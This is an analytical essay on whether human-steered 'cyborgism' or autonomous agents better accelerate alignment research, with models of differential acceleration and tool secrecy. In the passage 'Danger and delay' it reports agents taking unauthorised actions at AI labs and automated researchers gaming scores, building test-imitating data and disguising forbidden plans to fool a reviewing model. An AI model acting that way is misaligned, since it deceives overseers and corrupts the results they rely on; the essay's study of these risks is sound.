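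All of this comes from OpenAI's own measurements, and an AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded. The published success rates exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes. That is sensible for coding, but it would also exclude most conceptual work, where the outcome may stay uncertain for years.

### Research that people can check

Carlsmith's essay distinguishes three kinds of research, and the distinction fits these results. In the first, people can judge progress by a single number. In the second, which he calls normal science after Kuhn, people have to decide whether an experiment was worth doing and what it means, but further experiments, and sometimes a proof, can show that they were wrong. In the third, conceptual research, people think and argue until they reach a view, and no later experiment or proof settles whether they were right. He includes philosophy and futurism here, along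 with some alignment research, such as work on the nature of agency or on overall safety strategies.

| Kind of research | How people check it | What agents did in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One number to improve | A program computes the score | Beat one-off human ideas on seven alignment failures |
| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and sometimes proofs | Did the engineering, but experts rejected both papers |
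| Conceptual | Thinking and arguing | No comparable test |

The second row shows agents failing in a way that developers know how to work on. The graders could see at once that the papers were poor, and developers can train a system on a reliable signal like that. Carlsmith is optimistic about normal science for this reason. Kirgis and colleagues add that if AI reviewers could judge research reliably, training against their verdicts might bring quick progress. Nobody knows yet whether they can, since a reviewer that rejects everything would also have rejected these two papers.

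An agent could fail at conceptual research without anyone noticing. It might propose a definition of a safe oracle and argue persuasively, but wrongly, that the definition works. No experiment would expose the error until someone built the oracle. Carlsmith points out that experts already disagree about which human alignment research is good, so it isn't clear whose judgment the system should match. He finds current models decent at philosophy, better than most smart undergraduates, so producing conceptual work may be less difficult than knowing when to trust it.

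In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues base an argument on this difficulty. They consider a plan in which each generation of agents helps to align the next, and assume that no agent sabotages the work. They worry that the research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving everyone confident in an unsafe successor. If the chance of such an error were 5% in each generation, the chance of at least one in ten generations would be about 40%.

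Carlsmith's partial answer is that automated empirical researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on methods for checking AI work, and people could then apply the best methods to conceptual research. He is cautiously optimistic that building the first such researchers will not require major conceptual advances that people can't check. But the experiments need cases where someone knows the right answer, and these are scarce in the subjects where help matters most.

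So the agents' results counter the 2023 argument only for the part of alignment research that has agreed tests and is no longer pre-paradigmatic. Even there, people had to do some conceptual work first. Chen and colleagues' agents never had to decide what deception is, because the researchers had already defined it as stating something the model privately knows to be false when under pressure. In 2023 Dupuis and janus described the models of the time as useful only for very narrow tasks, and a half-hour training run against a fixed score is still a narrow task. But they underestimated how much alignment research people could turn into tasks of that kind.

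Human steering also has an advantage over agents in conceptual research. Carlsmith notes that people judge research partly by how it was produced, for example by whether they believe a colleague was honestly trying to get it right. A researcher who chose every paragraph of an argument knows more about its origin than one who receives a finished paper from an agent. Her knowledge is incomplete, since the text can also influence her choices, but she has seen where the argument could have gone another way. Nobody has tested whether this makes her better at catching errors.

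### Danger and delay

In 2026, agents at AI laboratories took unauthorised actions serious enough that OpenAI paused some of its training. This supports the safety objection to agents in *Cyborgism*, because a base model whose output goes only to a person's screen can't break into anything.

OpenAI's dates also bear on the forecast that agents would become useful and dangerous at about the same time. On 7 August it had preliminary evidence that Astra, its newest model, might have critical cyber capabilities under its safety framework. A month later it announced the research intern. But skill at attacking computers falls far short of the power to take control away from humanity, and weaker models were already useful. Chen and colleagues got their results from Opus 4.8, which wasn't Anthropic's strongest model. So the useful period has begun, and no one can say how long it will last.

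A smaller danger is that automated researchers cheat. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these resubmitted an unchanged model so that noise might give it a better score. Others built training data that imitated a test, or disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewing model would approve it. Only one of the 39, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three for its failure. Chen and colleagues warn that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one might tamper with the scoring.

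None of this shows that alignment researchers gained much by avoiding agents. Leike had admitted that a system that speeds up alignment research might be similar in design to one that speeds up AI research even more. But he expected others to automate AI research anyway, at a pace set by the quality of the models. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more pessimistic about this overlap. It argues that unaligned systems are far easier to build than aligned ones, so insights that apply to both mostly help people build unaligned ones.

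Leike was right that others would build agents, and they did so for reasons unrelated to alignment, such as selling coding tools. Nobody can know what would have happened since 2023 if more researchers had declined to improve agents, but a few dozen researchers declining to do so is very unlikely to have slowed such large companies.

OpenAI's restrictions in August show how easily the effort moves elsewhere. In the week after it confined Astra to more secure environments, the computing power given to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2%. The amount given to its other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss, which implies that the total fell by only about 2%.

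A restriction could instead cover every company and every model. Dupuis and janus expected humanity to lose control unless people managed to coordinate. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that, on the same weekend the intern was announced, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry and for mandatory safety rules. Carlsmith also considers restraint on capabilities extremely important, but he worries that long pauses will be hard to achieve, so he wants automated alignment research to make the most of short ones. He sees the fear of powerful agents, which led Dupuis and janus away from automation, as a reason to pursue it.

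### Cyborg periods

In *Cyborg Periods* (2023), Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar suggest that the better choice between cyborgs and agents may vary by field and over time. A field begins in a human period. It may then enter a cyborg period, in which people working with AI do better than either alone, and later an AI period, in which human help adds nothing or gets in the way. Chess and Go went through all three. In 2023 they thought that programming, trading and visual art were arguably in their cyborg periods. A cyborg period may be very short, and some fields may skip it.

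Their "cyborg" is any person working with AI, so a programmer who supervises five agents counts, though she would not under Dupuis and janus's definition. Under this broader definition, the 2026 results suggest that different parts of alignment research are in different periods. The agents that started from human ideas did no better than those that chose their own, as one would expect in an AI period, at least for failures with good tests. Open-ended experiments look more like a cyborg period, because agents can do the engineering but need someone to tell them when a result is too weak or an approach is worth another try. OpenAI's researchers still intervene in most of the longer tasks that succeed.

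Chen and colleagues propose a similar division of labour, in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. This lets one person direct much more work than Loom does. If each six-hour task needed one half-hour intervention, she could keep twelve agents busy, while a Loom user has to read every paragraph before the next one can begin. But the person directing agents sees much less of how each result came about.

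Conceptual alignment research may still be in its human period or just entering a cyborg one, and we can't tell which from the tests so far. If it is entering a cyborg period, a researcher could work with a base model, a chat model that challenges their ideas, or an agent that tries several approaches at their direction while they stop any that look wrong.

Kulveit and Hadshar care most about the order in which fields change. In some of their scenarios AI takes over coordinating people before it takes over AI research, and in another AI research comes first. They think even a brief cyborg period could be pivotal, because what people do with their extra ability in one field affects how later transitions go. The order matters for alignment research too. If agents take over capabilities research while conceptual alignment research still needs a person at every step, alignment researchers will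 have to judge systems that capabilities research keeps replacing.

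## Differential acceleration

Premise 8 is that cyborgism would speed up alignment research more than capabilities research. If it helped both equally, a solution to alignment would arrive sooner, but so would the danger. One commenter on *Cyborgism* thought a main risk of augmenting people in any way was that progress might speed up everywhere, with no net benefit.

### Changing the order of inventions

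The idea of favouring some research for safety's sake is older than language models. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) called it differential technological development, which means trying to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. He doubted that a ban could reliably stop a technology with large commercial potential, but thought people could influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order. He argued, for example, that vaccines should come before new biological weapons. He considered developments that help attack and defence equally to be neutral for security, unless they came from a responsible country, which would then gain an advantage over potential enemies.

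Bostrom's 2002 examples of technologies worth promoting included intelligence augmentation, a category that covers cyborgism, and superintelligence, because it could help with other risks. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) suspects that few people today would call work on superintelligence a safety measure. He wonders whether such judgments depend on which danger people are discussing at the time, since in 2002 they more often discussed nanotechnology.

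He finds the same ambiguity in brain-computer interfaces. Some well-informed people tell him these are obviously protective because they might put humans on a more equal footing with future AI, while others tell him they are obviously dangerous. Dupuis and janus's speculative route for cyborgism ends with hardware of this kind. Betz's *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (2017), a map of the arguments in Bostrom's 2014 book, shows that the principle supports both sides of the debate on cognitive enhancement. Smarter people might be better able to control a superintelligence, but enhancement is also a path to building one.

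Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned Bostrom's idea into a principle for governments and funders. Their model was climate policy, where low-emission technologies reduce the harm of older ones. They add that the principle is useful only to someone who can foresee a technology's effects and influence its timing. In 2024 they published the work in a journal under a new name, *Risk-sensitive innovation*. Their forum post *Differential technology development preprint on the concept* sorts technologies into four kinds:

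| Kind | What it does | Example in this debate |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Causes harm or could cause a catastrophe | A powerful agent with its own goals |
| Safety | Modifies a risky technology to reduce the harm | A method that aligns the agent |
| Defensive | Reduces the risk without modifying the technology | Better computer security |
| Substitute | Gives similar benefits with less risk | A person steering a base model |

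The examples do not come from "Cyborgism". Loom is a substitute for a research agent, but it could also help someone build any of the other three, so its effect on risk depends on who uses it and for what.

Dupuis and janus adopt only the part of Bostrom's principle about acceleration. They say attempts to buy time by slowing capabilities research are mostly outside the scope of their post.

### The condition for finishing first

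Suppose that, at today's pace, alignment research needs another A years and AI systems will become dangerously capable in C years. If a tool makes alignment research a times as fast and capabilities research c times as fast, the two times become A/a and C/c. Alignment comes first only if A/a is smaller than C/c, which is the same as

a/c > A/C

With A = 10 and C = 8, the ratio a/c has to exceed 1.25.

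| Speed-up of alignment (a) | Speed-up of capabilities (c) | Years to alignment | Years to dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 6.7 | 6.2 |
| 1.5 | 1.1 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 8.3 | 8 |

In the third row, the tool favours alignment research, but alignment still finishes about six months too late. In the fourth, alignment finishes about seven months early. In the last row, the tool is perfectly selective but fails because its effect is too small. A speed-up of 1.2 matches METR's higher estimate for programmers, which was probably too low.

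Premise 8 is therefore too weak. If alignment is behind, the tool must favour alignment research by enough to put it ahead. If alignment is already ahead, a tool that helps capabilities research more can reverse the order. With A = 8 and C = 10, speed-ups of 1.2 for alignment and 1.6 for capabilities would turn alignment's two-year lead into a five-month lag.

When a is greater than c, the tool changes the winner only if A/C lies between 1 and a/c. Nobody knows A/C, but suppose someone thinks it lies between a tenth and ten, with every doubling in that range equally likely. They would give a tool with speed-ups of 1.5 and 1.1 about a 7% chance of changing the winner, and one with 1.5 and 1.3 about 3%. A 7% chance matters a great deal if humanity's future depends on the result, but most of the time the tool would change only the finishing dates.

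### What the two dates leave out

C depends on decisions as well as on research. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for a 2025 report on the dangers of AI, was proposing to delay superintelligence until 2040. If dangerous capabilities also waited until then, C would be about 14, and in the example alignment would finish four years before them without any tool. A much smaller delay would be enough, since slowing capabilities research by a little over a fifth would let alignment finish first, as would a tool with a/c just above 1.25. Bostrom was sceptical of bans, but Nielsen defends them as partial solutions, like door locks, which are worth having even though they don't stop a determined burglar.

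Alignment is also unlikely to be solved all at once. A method that catches most deception could prevent some disasters years before anyone has a complete solution, and might persuade companies to wait for one. But a complete solution helps only once developers use it. If they took a year to adopt it, the seven-month lead in the example would disappear.

The model also treats all years as equally useful. Betz's map includes Bostrom's argument that society will start preparing seriously for superintelligence only when a large effort to build it is under way. Alignment researchers also learn some things only by studying capable models. So part of A may have to wait for progress on C, and a year gained late may be more useful than one gained now.

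### Wordy research and testable research

Dupuis and janus write that any tool should be expected to help both alignment and capabilities research by default. One reason they give for hope is that alignment research relies more on language, so a tool that produces text might help it more.

Amdahl's law shows how much this could matter. Suppose the tool triples the speed of half the work in alignment and a fifth of the work in capabilities. Then a = 1.5 and c = 1.15, so a/c is 1.3 and alignment finishes first in the example. If the tool only doubled the speed of that work, a/c would be 1.2 and capabilities would finish first. Helping with a larger share of alignment work is therefore most useful when the tool speeds up that work a lot.

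The calculation assumes that in both fields, base models triple the speed of the work they help with, which is doubtful. Capabilities researchers can usually test the ideas they keep, so they get much more from a base model's varied ideas than researchers who can only discard the bad ones. Alignment research lacks quick tests, which is partly why it relies so much on writing, so its researchers usually benefit less.

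Dupuis and janus themselves give a reason to expect a large gain for capabilities research. The field has advanced largely by trial and error, so its researchers might benefit a lot from thinking better. Their most useful step may also be a small one, like chain-of-thought prompting, which janus learned about by steering GPT-3. A tool builder pointed out in a forum discussion that the technique later shaped the training of o1, OpenAI's 2024 model that reasons at length before it answers.

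An insight like that shortens C directly, regardless of how the tool affects daily work. In the successful example, with speed-ups of 1.5 and 1.1, alignment would lose again if an insight saved capabilities researchers more than eight months of their remaining eight years, though only a very important insight would save that much.

### Keeping the tools within a community

The second hope is that the tools stay with alignment researchers. Loom takes practice to use, and Dupuis and janus suggest "soft barriers" to its spread, such as not giving public demonstrations and not building systems that work well straight away. If these were not enough, they would keep parts of the work closed-source and restrict access. This resembles Bostrom's exception for responsible countries, because a neutral tool can improve safety if only careful people have it.

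To estimate how much secrecy this takes, suppose the tool makes anyone who uses it 1.5 times as fast in either field, and that all researchers in a field contribute equally. If every alignment researcher adopts it, alignment finishes first in the example only if fewer than 40% of capabilities researchers adopt it too. If only half of the alignment researchers adopt it, the alignment speedup *a* falls to 1.25, and the two fields finish together even if no capabilities researcher uses the tool.

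Dupuis and janus concede that dual use is the "weakest link". They expect a strong inverse relationship between how well the barriers work and how much the tools speed up research. A tool that takes six months to learn keeps out casual users in both alignment and capabilities research. It may keep out more alignment researchers than capabilities researchers, since a large AI company can pay a few employees to practise.

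Secrecy might also be needed only for a limited time. In the example, alignment would win only if capabilities researchers all got the same tool more than four years later. The code was easier to contain than the method, since anyone who had heard of Loom could build their own version. Dupuis and janus described it in a public post, with a screenshot, and invited interested readers to join a Discord server. In the comments, janus said that the open-source version was old and hard to use, and that newer versions were proprietary or not publicly accessible.

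Keeping a tool secret also depends on everyone who has it. Dupuis and janus mention the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for a group to do something harmful because only one member has to think it's a good idea. If 20 people have the tool and each independently has a 5% chance of deciding to publish it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The dual-use worry is less pressing in one respect than it was in 2023. A company whose researchers direct many agents at once has little reason to steer a base model a paragraph at a time, so publishing Loom would probably raise c only slightly. But the agents speed up the company's work even without Loom, which shortens C, so alignment researchers need a larger speed-up.

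### Leaving the model unchanged

Dupuis and janus also promise not to make models more agentic. This is their best-supported reason, because a branching interface doesn't change the model. The promise removes one way cyborgism could speed up capabilities research, but someone could still use the same interface to plan a better training run. For this reason, a commenter who accepted that the tools posed no greater alignment risk than other technology still worried about dual use.

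Keeping the work separate from capabilities research would also be harder later. janus wanted to collect feedback from users and train personal models on it, and *Cyborgism* warns in a footnote that this could become ordinary capabilities research if people did it carelessly. Another footnote proposes a stricter test than whether the work directly improves a model: whether it shortens the time left to solve alignment. By that test, a capabilities researcher's use of an unmodified model would also count as advancing capabilities.

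Even a tool that nobody uses to build AI can create new dangers. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) argues that intelligence augmentation may help people resist a rogue superintelligence but also give them new ways to misuse their own abilities. He quotes John von Neumann, who thought in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lay too close together to separate.

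### Should such tools be published?

The tool builder who mentioned o1 had first defended openness, arguing that a good interface improves the connection between a person and an existing AI system without changing the system. The builder argued that people who saw such an interface might make similar tools instead of the opaque products that large companies prefer. The builder also thought that models have abilities nobody has yet drawn out, known as a capabilities overhang, and that people would eventually find them anyway.

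The other participant agreed that the discoveries would come, but thought delay was valuable because the work of preventing disaster has to be finished first. They thought public tools would help people building dangerous AI more than people trying to make it safe. They thought the same about public chat assistants and insights about AI in general, and said they leaned towards this view but were not certain.

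The builder then accepted that experiments with good tools can lead to unexpected advances in AI, and that people might be able to keep others from exploiting an overhang for a while. But the builder thought no one should release the code unless the benefit would "overwhelmingly favor alignment research", so that the decision wouldn't depend on a precise estimate of who gains more.

This is a sensible standard when nobody can measure a or c, because it leaves a margin for error. If a tool's true ratio were equally likely to be 1.6 or 0.8, its average would be a favourable 1.2, but in the example the tool would be as likely to make things worse as to avert disaster. Few tools for thinking would meet the builder's standard, however, since better thinking is useful in both fields.

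The benefits of openness are mostly missing from this exchange. Dupuis and janus say they need short feedback loops with users, and fewer users means less feedback. Outsiders also can't check whether a secret tool works, so the evidence for it stays anecdotal. Alignment researchers working alone or at universities depend more on public tools than companies that can write their own do. One compromise would be to publish tests of the method, including failures, while sharing the best tools only with alignment researchers. But capabilities researchers would still learn from a successful test that the method was worth copying.

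### If alignment research acquires a paradigm

The argument from wordiness depends on premise 2, that alignment research is pre-paradigmatic. As researchers agree on problems and tests, their work will become more like capabilities research. Chen and colleagues set agents to work on alignment failures, and the agents ran half-hour training jobs to raise a score. A tool that speeds up such jobs would also speed up much of capabilities research.

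If the tool helps with 30% of alignment work instead of half, and everything else in the Amdahl example stays the same, a falls to 1.25 and a/c to 1.08. Alignment then takes 8 years, and dangerous capabilities take 6.9. But agreement on methods would probably also shorten A. If it cut A from ten years to five, alignment would be finished first even without the tool.

The change may also continue to come unevenly. If researchers settle the testable problems first, the remaining work will be mostly conceptual, and a tool for developing arguments could again favour alignment. Dupuis and janus's case for a selective tool was always strongest for conceptual work. But in this kind of work researchers are also least able to tell whether the tool's ideas are good, and producing mistaken ideas faster doesn't advance alignment.
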